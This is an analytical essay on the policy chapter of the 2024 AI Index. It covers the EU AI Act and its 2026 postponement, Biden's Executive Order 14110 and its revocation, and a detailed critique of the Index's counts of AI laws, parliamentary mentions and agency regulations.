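# The policy chapter of the 2024 AI Index: the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and the counts of AI laws, rules and spending

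## The chapter and the two policies it put first: the EU AI Act and Biden's order

The AI Index is an annual report of data on artificial intelligence, including research output, technical performance, investment, education and public opinion. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes it under a steering committee drawn from universities and industry. Chapter 7 of the seventh edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, published in April 2024, covers what governments did about AI in 2023. The chapter begins with a timeline of events, followed by counts of AI-related laws and of mentions of AI in parliaments, a survey of national AI strategies, counts of US and EU AI regulations, and figures for US public spending on AI.

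A bill is a proposal before a legislature and has no legal force. It becomes a law, or statute, when the legislature passes it and, in the United States, the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. In American usage, a regulation is a detailed rule that an executive agency writes under powers that a law gives it. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. In the EU, however, a regulation can itself be a law, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) pass together. The AI Act is this kind of regulation.

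The chapter has five highlights, which Stanford HAI repeats on its website:

- The number of AI-related regulations in the United States rose sharply, to 25 in 2023.
- The EU and the United States advanced "landmark" policies, the AI Act and President Biden's executive order.
- Members of Congress proposed more than twice as many AI-related bills as in 2022.
- Mentions of AI in legislatures around the world nearly doubled.
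- More US agencies than before issued AI-related regulations.

### The timeline of 2023

The second highlight draws on the timeline, a list of 17 events that the steering committee picked as some of the most significant of the year. Ten are American, four are British, two are Chinese and one is from the EU. Biden's order and the voluntary safety pledges that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July are two of the American events. The other eight are bills in Congress. They would have clarified the Defense Department's authority to buy AI security tools, trained federal managers in AI, set up a national AI commission, ordered studies of AI's effect on jobs and its biological risks, screened American investment in sensitive technologies abroad, created a shared computing resource for researchers, and banned deceptive AI-made content about candidates for federal office.

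None of the eight became law as a bill of its own, and they lapsed when the Congress that received them ended on 3 January 2025. The investment bill came closest. The timeline lists it as a measure that the Senate "passes", but senators only attached it, by a large majority, to their version of the yearly defence bill, and negotiators for the two chambers then left it out of the final text. Congress did enact a screening scheme for outbound investment in December 2025, inside the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The Stanford AI Index team warns that large bills may contain smaller AI ones, and counting eight failed bills therefore understates what Congress eventually did with their ideas.

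The list records, with dates, what a well-informed committee at an American university thought important in early 2024. It cannot show how often governments acted, which countries acted most, or whether anything changed as a result. It has no stated selection rule, and it has significant omissions, including the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries issued on the same day as Biden's order. A bill that never left committee also gets about as much space as the AI Act, so a reader who treats the ten American entries as a measure of American lawmaking will greatly overestimate how much lawmaking the United States did.

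### The EU AI Act: from deal to law

The last event on the timeline is the political deal on the AI Act of 9 December 2023, but the highlights call the Act "a landmark piece of legislation enacted in 2024". In April 2024 this was premature, although Parliament's vote on 13 March had left little doubt about the outcome. The resolution Parliament adopted that day, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), was a first-reading position, which needs the Council's assent to become law. The Council gave it on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The two institutions signed the Act on 13 June and published it on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* records.

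The Act regulates AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. Practices at the top level are illegal, and there are now nine of them:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or security-camera footage to build face-recognition databases
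- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Several of these bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live face recognition to search for an abduction victim if they have prior authorisation.

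The high-risk level comes below the bans, and a system can fall into it in two ways. The first is through product safety law, when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo a third-party check under the EU rules listed in the Act's Annex I. The Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding on credit and identifying people remotely by their biometrics. A provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) can avoid the Annex III classification by documenting that the system poses no significant risk, but it must still register the system in an EU database. Transparency rules apply at the third level, where people must be told that they are dealing with a chatbot and providers must mark synthetic content.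 The risk tiers place no obligations on other systems.

Providers of high-risk systems have most of the duties. Under the text that the Council of the European Union sent for adoption, they must run a quality management system that covers design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market, and the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Importers and distributors must check that the system has the required paperwork and the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign of conformity.

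The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system presents a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A firm takes over the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The same applies to a firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants.

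### General-purpose models and fines

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted uses of AI into risk tiers. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the class that includes the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. These rules apply to a model however it is used. Providers must draw up technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose "systemic risk".

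That label brings heavier obligations: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft and attack. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since this is hard to judge in advance, a model is presumed to have such capabilities under the European Commission's *Article 51* if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can change the threshold too, and will need to as hardware and algorithms improve. The timeline's entry on the Act includes none of this, and the only duty it lists for generative AI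 is to meet "transparency standards".

INNOQ's *Article 99* lists three limits on fines, each the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. The limits are €35 million or 7% for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving false information. In the first two cases, the percentage is the higher amount once turnover exceeds €500 million, so the fixed sums hardly matter to a large technology company. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The European Commission fines providers of general-purpose models, and its *Article 101* caps those fines at the higher of €15 million or 3% for intentional or negligent breaches.

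The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted in early 2026 that, a year after the first eight bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, despite the Act's high maximum fines.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The Act's duties begin in stages, and in July 2026 the EU changed the schedule through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or "Digital Omnibus on AI". That regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the following position for early December 2026.

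| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans; AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but a softer literacy duty | Yes |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output | Yes |
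| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules in the second row. More importantly, the last two rows show that the high-risk duties, the core of the 2021 proposal, do not yet bind anyone.

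Parliament voted on the postponement on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. The official reason for the postponement is that the national authorities and technical standards were not ready in time. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement; without standards, every company has to work out for itself what the law requires. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that date and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation.

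The omnibus also changed some of the Act's rules. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The definition of "safety component" is narrower and excludes functions that only add convenience or efficiency. Machinery moves to its own sectoral law, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028. The omnibus also tightened the Act by adding the ban on "nudification" tools and on AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to providers whose systems are intended to produce such output, and to those whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly produce it because they lack reasonable safeguards.

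Under the transitional rules, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and companies may sell further units of the same model under the same exemption. Moving the start from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore gives companies sixteen more months to release Annex III systems that may never have to comply. Systems for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

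Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act overregulates, that its demands on high-risk systems are excessive, and that the changes only give Brussels more time. "Cosmetic" is mostly right for the high-risk duties, since the omnibus moved their dates and left their content largely alone. It is less accurate for machinery, which now has a different regime, and for the new ban. It is hard to judge whether the demands are excessive before any company has had to meet them.

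### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies, with deadlines. One part, Section 4.2, directly affected AI developers. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, within 90 days, from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are, broadly, large general models that could pose a serious danger to security, for example by helping people make biological weapons. A company had to report its training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves), and how it protected those weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

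Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, along with a condition on networking speed. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The general threshold for models was ten times the EU's and brought fewer obligations. The order required developers to report, whereas the EU rules also require providers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks. The order created no licensing requirement and gave no agency the power to stop a release.

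A president needs authority from a statute to impose duties on private companies. For the reporting rules, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the government gather information about the industrial base. Critics in Congress and industry objected that a law about defence supplies was a poor fit for commercial software. The Commerce Department began demanding reports under the act in January 2024. In September it proposed a rule to require them regularly, but it never completed the rule.

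The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, 270 days to write guidelines for managing the risks of generative AI, for secure software development and for red-team testing. NIST published several of these voluntary guidelines in July 2024. The order also directed the White House budget office to set minimum safeguards for agencies' own use of AI, every major agency to appoint a chief AI officer, and the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of a national research computing resource, much like the one in the timeline's CREATE AI Act. The president could only "encourage" the Federal Communications Commission to look at AI in telecommunications, because it is an independent agency. The Stanford AI Index's short entry on the order mentions NIST, the Department of Education and the communications regulator, but omits the reporting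 duty, the provision that came nearest to regulating AI developers.

### Revocation, and what outlasted it

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It made American dominance in AI the stated policy and called for an action plan within 180 days. It also required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

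That last instruction was necessary because revoking an order does not automatically undo the work agencies have finished under it. The reporting duty ended, and so did the proposed rule. Much else continued in altered form. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its guidance to agencies but kept the chief AI officers and a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with more emphasis on competitiveness and national security. NIST's guidelines on generative AI remained available, and the research computing pilot continued. The new administration kept these measures, which were mostly voluntary or internal to government, because it had a use for them.

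As law, the AI Act has clearly proved more durable than Biden's order. The order lasted less than fifteen months, and revoking it took one signature. The Act remains in force, and postponing part of it took a Commission proposal, votes in Parliament and the Council, and a published amendment. The difference is smaller when measured by what companies have actually had to do. American developers faced a reporting demand within three months of the order, while more than two years after the Act entered into force, its high-risk chapter still does not apply. The fairest comparison is between the two sets of rules for large models. The American rules operated for about a year, and a future president could try to restore them by another order because the Defense Production Act is still in force. The European rules have applied since August 2025, already longer than Executive Order 14110 lasted,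 and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them.

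## Counts of laws, bills and parliamentary mentions

Unlike the timeline, the counts of laws and parliamentary mentions follow stated rules, so readers can check how the counts were made and find their errors.

### How the team counted laws

The Stanford AI Index team searched the websites of national legislatures in 128 countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language. It also searched for and counted laws from Hong Kong and Macao. The team counted a law if the phrase appeared anywhere in its text and the law had completed the whole legislative process, including a president's signature or royal assent, between 2016 and 2023. It excluded laws that were since repealed. Where a database allowed searches of titles only, the team used the website's general search function.

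Two people then coded each law for its relevance to AI, its approach and its subject. A third coder decided when they disagreed. The method note has no figure for how often that happened.

A law of high relevance is fundamentally about AI. The AI Index gives the example of the American AI Training Act of 2022, which requires AI training for staff of federal agencies. Its example of medium relevance is the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, which covers defence programmes in general but has sections on measuring AI performance and developing the Defense Department's AI capabilities. A law of low relevance mentions AI only in passing. A US spending act for 2019, which funds energy and water projects, Congress, military construction and veterans' services, got this grade because it mainly encourages agencies to consider workforce training in fields such as cybersecurity, energy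 and AI.

The coders assigned an approach and a subject only to laws of medium or high relevance. The approach could be expansive, restrictive, both or neither. An expansive law builds up a country's AI capacity, for instance by creating a network of public supercomputers, while a restrictive law limits the use of AI, for instance by setting rules for facial recognition. The coders took the subjects from the list of policy areas that the US Congress applies to its own bills.

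A phrase search catches laws in which AI is incidental, which is why the relevance grades matter. It also misses laws that regulate the same technology under another name, such as "automated decision systems", and later coding cannot recover them. The count also depends on drafting habits, since ten AI provisions produce one entry if a parliament puts them into a single budget act and ten if it passes them separately. Because the team searched only national legislatures, the count cannot include the EU AI Act, which applies in 27 countries.

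### National laws from 2016 to 2023

By this method, 32 of the 128 countries had passed at least one AI-related law, for a total of 148 laws. Legislatures passed 28 of these in 2023, down from 39 in 2022. Of the 28, two were of high relevance, 18 of medium and eight of low.

The yearly figures in the chart (1, 3, 13, 12, 26, 30, 39 and 28) add up to 152, not 148. The years from 2018 onwards sum to exactly 148, so that total probably leaves out the four laws from 2016 and 2017. The other charts support the higher number, with 99 laws of medium or high relevance and 53 of low relevance. The discrepancy changes none of the findings.

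Nearly all of the apparent decline in 2023 comes from laws that mention AI in passing. Laws of low relevance fell from 18 to eight, while laws of medium or high relevance went from 21 to 20. The number of laws with substantial AI content was almost flat from 2020 to 2023, at 18, 20, 21 and 20 a year. The total's steep climb to 2022 and its fall afterwards therefore don't accurately describe what legislatures were doing about AI.

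The Stanford AI Index team also saw "a growing shift toward restrictive legislation", but the number of laws labeled restrictive rose by only one a year worldwide, from five in 2020 to eight in 2023, when 13 were labeled expansive. The team noted that the subjects of laws broadened in 2023, with two laws in each of six policy areas. But economics and public finance was still the largest subject that year, with five laws, as it was over the whole period.

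The 28 laws passed in 2023 came from 15 countries. Belgium passed five, and France, South Korea and the United Kingdom passed three each. Over the whole period the United States led with 23, ahead of Portugal with 15 and Belgium with 12. The Belgian figure is somewhat suspect because the sample laws in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) include a Belgian royal decree that set up a committee to advise on AI policy. The Belgian government issues royal decrees without a vote in parliament, so this one does not fit the rule that a legislature must pass the law. An American executive order with the same content would not have been counted.

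### How the national totals changed in later editions

A running total of laws should only grow, apart from the occasional repeal. The totals in successive editions do not behave like this.

| Country | 2016–23, in the 2024 edition | 2016–24, in the 2025 edition | 2016–25, in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| Russia | 10 | 20 | 5 |
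| Italy | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| France | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Portugal | 15 | 20 | Not covered |
| Belgium | 12 | 18 | Not covered |

The changes between the first two columns are mostly ordinary growth. Russia passed seven of its laws in 2024, and the team also found three earlier ones. The sample shrank to 114 countries because some legislative databases had become hard to reach. The count of laws for 2023 rose from 28 to 30, and the count for 2024 was 40.

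The last column comes from a different dataset. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) took its national figures from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital policy measures, and covered only the G20 countries, so it left out Portugal and Belgium, which were second and third in the 2024 edition. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert automatically searches legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", then combines AI analysis of the legal texts with manual checks.

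Russia's total fell by three quarters, even though more search terms should find more laws. The most likely reason is that the later steps remove laws in which AI is marginal. If so, the earlier editions counted laws that mention AI, while the 2026 edition comes closer to counting laws about AI. The newer count is more useful for most purposes, but it cannot be combined with the earlier ones in a single series, so the 2026 edition's figure of 11 laws for 2025 does not show a drop from 40.

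Even a perfect count of laws would be a poor measure of how strictly or how well a country governs AI. Stanford HAI warns that volume is "not a measure of significance", since one major law can outweigh dozens of narrow ones, and Our World in Data includes the same caution with the data. This caution applies especially to the relevance grades, which measure how much of a law is about AI, not what it requires. The AI Training Act, for example, has the highest grade but places no duty on any company.

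The 2024 edition also lists 75 national AI strategies, which are government plans for developing and using AI. Canada published the first in March 2017. Governments published 24 in 2019, the peak year, and eight in 2023. Stanford HAI cautions that the strategies show what governments intended, not what they carried out.

### Mentions of AI in parliaments

To measure political attention to AI, the Stanford AI Index team searched the minutes of parliamentary proceedings for "artificial intelligence" in 80 countries according to the main text, or 82 according to the appendix. Mentions rose 74%, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, which the team described as "nearly doubled". The term appeared at least once in the minutes of 48 countries according to the main text, or 49 according to the highlights.

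The unit of counting matters far more than these small discrepancies. Suppose a parliament debates an AI bill on Monday, and speakers use the phrase 30 times. On Tuesday it debates farming, and one member uses the phrase once. Counting every use gives 31 mentions, while counting the sittings where the phrase was used gives two.

For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI began counting several mentions in the same session as one. The world total for 2023 became 1,557, 28% lower than in the 2024 edition, partly because the sample shrank to 75 countries and territories. Britain had the most mentions in the 2024 edition, with 1,490 for 2016–23, but its total in the 2025 edition was 710 for the longer period of 2016–24.

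Spain's total rose from 886 to 1,200, which put it in first place. The 2025 edition has 314 Spanish mentions for 2024, exactly the increase, so the rule that more than halved Britain's total left Spain's earlier total unchanged. The team had probably already been counting sessions or documents in Spain, but individual uses or speeches in Britain, because the two parliaments' search engines return different kinds of results. If so, the 2024 ranking, with Britain first and Spain second, compared different things. The team called the resulting differences from earlier totals "minor", although Britain's was large.

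China's National People's Congress meets once a year and does not publish full proceedings, so the AI Index searched a single document for mentions of AI, the premier's annual report on the government's work. A low count for China therefore reflects limited publication and doesn't measure how much Chinese officials discuss AI.

The growth over time is more trustworthy than the ranking. Under the session rule, mentions rose by another 21% in 2024, to 1,889. Mentions of AI in the reports of US congressional committees also rose, reaching 136 in the 2023–24 Congress, 84% more than in the previous one. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI counted witnesses at congressional hearings on AI instead of mentions, and found 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump in 2023 fits the team's explanation that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, caught politicians' attention. None of these figures separates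 calls for regulation from praise for AI companies.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Members of Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, and one became law. That rate of about half a percent may understate how many of the bills were eventually enacted, because bills from 2023 could still pass in 2024 and others may have become part of larger acts.

The congressional calendar also explains part of the doubling. 2023 was the first year of a new Congress, when members reintroduce bills that lapsed with the old one. The calendar does not explain all of the increase, because the number of bills rose again in 2024, the second year of the same Congress. Stanford HAI counted 221 proposals for 2024, of which four passed, and revised the 2023 figure down to 171.

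State legislatures pass a much larger share of their AI-related bills. In 2023 they proposed 150, up from 61, and 38 became law, including seven in California, five in Virginia and three in Maryland. A year later the count for 2023 had risen from 38 to 49 because Stanford HAI had begun to include laws from a tracker run by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, even when they did not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". This also added laws from earlier years. The state maps show a total of 96 laws through 2023 in the 2024 edition and 134 in the 2025 edition, and California's count rose from 13 to 20.

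The states passed 131 such laws in 2024 and 150 in 2025, as many as they had proposed in 2023 by the original count. The rise from 49 to 131 is too large for a change of method to explain. The further rise to 150 is less certain. Legislatures in Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and the maps in the two latest editions imply that these four states passed 31 of the 2025 laws. The other 46 states passed about 120, fewer than the total for 2024. The counting rule may also differ between years. Stanford HAI describes the 2026 state count as a search for the phrase alone, but laws from the tracker appear to remain in the totals for earlier years.

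The laws in this count vary widely. A Massachusetts act of 2024 authorises $1.26 billion for information technology and broadband, of which $25 million, or 2%, is for AI in state government. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of the same year requires developers and users of high-risk systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring and housing. The state later postponed the act's main compliance dates to mid-2026. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits how far the government may regulate the use of computers and AI. Each counts as one law, so a total of 150 laws does not mean 150 new restrictions on AI companies.

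### Federal attempts to override state laws

Many of the state laws do bind companies, which has made them a target in Washington. A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, a principle called preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use preemption to block state regulation of AI for ten years, through a provision in a large spending bill. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July. By November Republicans were trying again, with language against enforcing state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt produced no law either.

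President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and it made some federal funding depend on states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. States remained free to legislate on child safety, data centres and their own purchases of AI.

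An order of this kind cannot repeal a state law. It works through lawsuits, which the government may lose, and through money, which a state may forgo. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of EPIC, which has contested every federal move towards preemption since that December, that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. The order did not stop the states, which were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

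In 2026, proposals in Congress to override state AI laws began to offer something in return. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill in June that would suspend state laws for three years, and one safety group criticised it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the suspension covers state laws related to AI development. Under a narrow reading, that would spare many laws on the use of AI, such as those on election deepfakes.

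The White House was negotiating a different trade that month. It offered to support federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital replicas of people if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). Free-speech groups objected. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The 2025 moratorium had offered defenders of state laws no federal rules to replace them.

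As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of these proposals, and state AI laws remain in force except where a court has blocked one. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of the next one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of control, but thinks it could lead to a federal standard.

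## Counts of US agency rules and EU regulations

Federal agencies can regulate AI without a new law from Congress. The 2024 edition's first highlight is the growth in their AI-related regulations, from one in 2016 to 25 in 2023, including a 56.3% rise in the last year. That percentage is correct, since the count for 2022 was 16. But the 25 documents are more varied than the word "regulations" suggests.

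### The Federal Register search

The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, has four main kinds of document: final rules, proposed rules, notices, and presidential documents such as executive orders. The Stanford AI Index team searched it for "artificial intelligence" and coded the results in the same way as the laws. The team did not specify in its method note which kinds of document it kept. It most likely counted final rules and presidential documents, because notices mention AI far too often to fit into a total of 25, and Stanford HAI describes the examples in the 2025 edition as "rules and executive orders".

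The Register's category of final rules also includes policy statements and interpretations of existing law, which create no new legal duties by themselves.

The table combines figures from three editions. "White House" stands for the Executive Office of the President.

| Year | All AI-related regulations | White House | Other agencies | Low relevance | Medium or high relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
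| 2020 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 2021 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 2022 | 16 | 3 | 13 | 11 | 5 |
| 2023 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| 2024 | 59 | 7 or fewer | 52 or more | No grades | No grades |
| 2025 | 58 | 28 | About 30 | No grades | No grades |

The highlight's starting point is weak because the 2016 figure is a single immigration document from the Department of Homeland Security, and the chart has no figure for 2017. Growth looks slower when measured from 2020, because the total fell in 2021 and only returned to its earlier level in 2022.

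The increase in regulations in 2023 is more meaningful than the changes in the number of laws, which came mostly from laws that mention AI only in passing. Six of the nine additional regulations were of medium or high relevance. Of the 25 regulations in 2023, four were of high relevance, the most in any year, seven were of medium relevance, and 14 mentioned AI only in passing.

### The Copyright Office and SEC examples

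The chapter names only two of the 25 documents. Its example of high relevance is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), on works that contain AI-generated material. The Federal Register files it as a rule, but the document's heading describes it as a "statement of policy". The guidance applies to AI the requirement that a copyrighted work must have a human author. A version of this requirement was in the Office's manual by 1973.

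The Office compares someone who only types a prompt to a client who commissions an artist. In its view, a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style is not the author, because the user does not choose the rhymes or the words of each line. People can still claim copyright in text they wrote themselves, in a creative arrangement of AI-generated material, or in sufficiently creative changes to it. The Office had made a similar decision a month earlier, when it accepted a graphic novel as a copyrightable work but refused protection for the individual images, which came from the image generator Midjourney.

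The guidance says applicants must disclose any AI-generated content that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. If they fail to disclose it, the Office may cancel the registration, and a court may disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that mattered to the decision. The guidance places no duties on AI companies, and it leaves the question that matters most to them, the use of copyrighted works in training, to a later inquiry.

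The chapter's example of medium relevance, a cybersecurity rule from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has much less to do with AI. It requires public companies to disclose significant cyber incidents and to regularly describe how they manage cyber risks and how their boards oversee them. In the rule's background section, the SEC (2023) warns that AI may make cyber threats worse, since researchers have shown that AI systems can produce attack code even for people who cannot program. According to CIO Dive, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporation finance division, made a similar point when he explained the rule and added that AI may also help companies defend themselves.

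None of the new disclosure duties is specifically about AI, so this rule would fit better under low relevance than medium, which the team defines as "meaningful mentions" of AI. One generous grade does not discredit the rest, but a team normally picks a clear case as its example, so the number of regulations with substantial AI content in 2023 was probably below 11.

The SEC rule is general and barely mentions AI, but it may still lead companies to disclose more about it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026), companies were preparing in January 2026 to disclose new cyber risks from AI, and lawyers expected the agency to keep examining such disclosures under its new chairman, Paul Atkins.

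### What the restrictive rules restricted

The coders labelled ten of the 11 regulations of medium or high relevance as restrictive and three as expansive, so at least two have both labels. In 2022 they had labelled four as restrictive. The Stanford AI Index team concluded that American regulation had "shifted significantly toward restriction".

However, a restrictive rule does not necessarily limit the use of AI in the United States. The chapter does not list the ten restrictive regulations, but several are probably export controls. Foreign trade and international finance was the most common subject in 2023, with three regulations, and four of the 25 came from the Industry and Security Bureau, which controls exports of sensitive technology for the Commerce Department. Limits on selling advanced chips to China reduce AI capacity there without restricting American users.

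### Biden's order and the 21 agencies

The White House and the Commerce Department each issued five AI-related regulations in 2023, more than any other body. The chapter does not name the White House's five, but Biden's order is very probably one of them, because it appeared in the Federal Register on 1 November 2023, it uses the search phrase throughout, and the later editions count executive orders as regulations.

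The chapter also highlights that 21 agencies issued AI-related regulations in 2023, up from 17 in 2022. This figure counts departments and their parts separately, as the Federal Register does. The copyright guidance, for example, counts once for the Copyright Office and once for its parent, the Library of Congress. A rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration also counts for the Labor Department, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's four regulations also count for the Commerce Department. In total, the chart has 38 agency credits for 25 regulations.

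Merging each part with its parent leaves 13 bodies in 2023, and their regulations add up to exactly 25. Doing the same for 2022 leaves eight bodies and 16 regulations. The highlight therefore counts too many agencies and understates the growth in their number, which was more than 60% by this count and 24% by the published one. Interest in AI spread through the government in 2023, although nine of the 13 bodies issued only one regulation each.

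### The EU count

The 2024 AI Index counts 22 AI-related regulations in 2022 and 32 in 2023 in EUR-Lex, the official database of EU law. The peak was 46 in 2021. Of the 32, two were of high relevance, 13 of medium and 17 of low. Seven of the ten additional regulations in 2023 mention AI only in passing, so the European increase is less meaningful than the American one.

The peak coincided with the start of the EU's 2021–27 budget, when the EU renewed many of its spending programmes. The chapter's examples of high relevance from that year are the regulations that set up Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme. The team defines a regulation of high relevance as one that "focuses entirely on AI or AI-related issues". Horizon Europe does not meet that definition, because it funds research of every kind, including work on cancer and climate change.

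The coders labelled 12 of the EU's 2023 regulations as expansive and eight as restrictive, so the EU looks friendlier to AI than the United States, contrary to their reputations. Much of the contrast comes from the different documents in the two counts. When Congress funds AI research, it passes a law, which goes into the count of laws. The American regulation count covers only agency rules, which mostly set conditions and limits. When the EU creates a funding programme, it adopts a regulation, which goes into the EUR-Lex count with all the others. In 2023, 13 documents came from the Council and nine from the European Parliament, the EU's two lawmaking bodies.

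The EU count for 2023 also omits the AI Act, because the team excluded preparatory documents such as proposals. The comparison is therefore between American export controls and European spending programmes, and leaves out the EU's main limits on AI. Even so, the share of labels that were restrictive grew from six of 21 in 2021 to eight of 20 in 2023.

The team states that it counted only documents with "binding regulatory authority", but one of its examples is a recommendation that the European Commission issued in December 2023 on protecting elections, including from political misinformation made with AI. Recommendations have no binding force under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, although national courts must take them into account when they interpret other law.

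The error probably arises because EUR-Lex files recommendations under "legal acts", one of the three categories that the team searched. Another of the three is consolidated texts, which combine a law with its later amendments for readers' convenience and have no legal effect of their own. The same law can therefore appear twice in a search, and the method note has no rule for removing duplicates.

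### The jump to 59 in 2024

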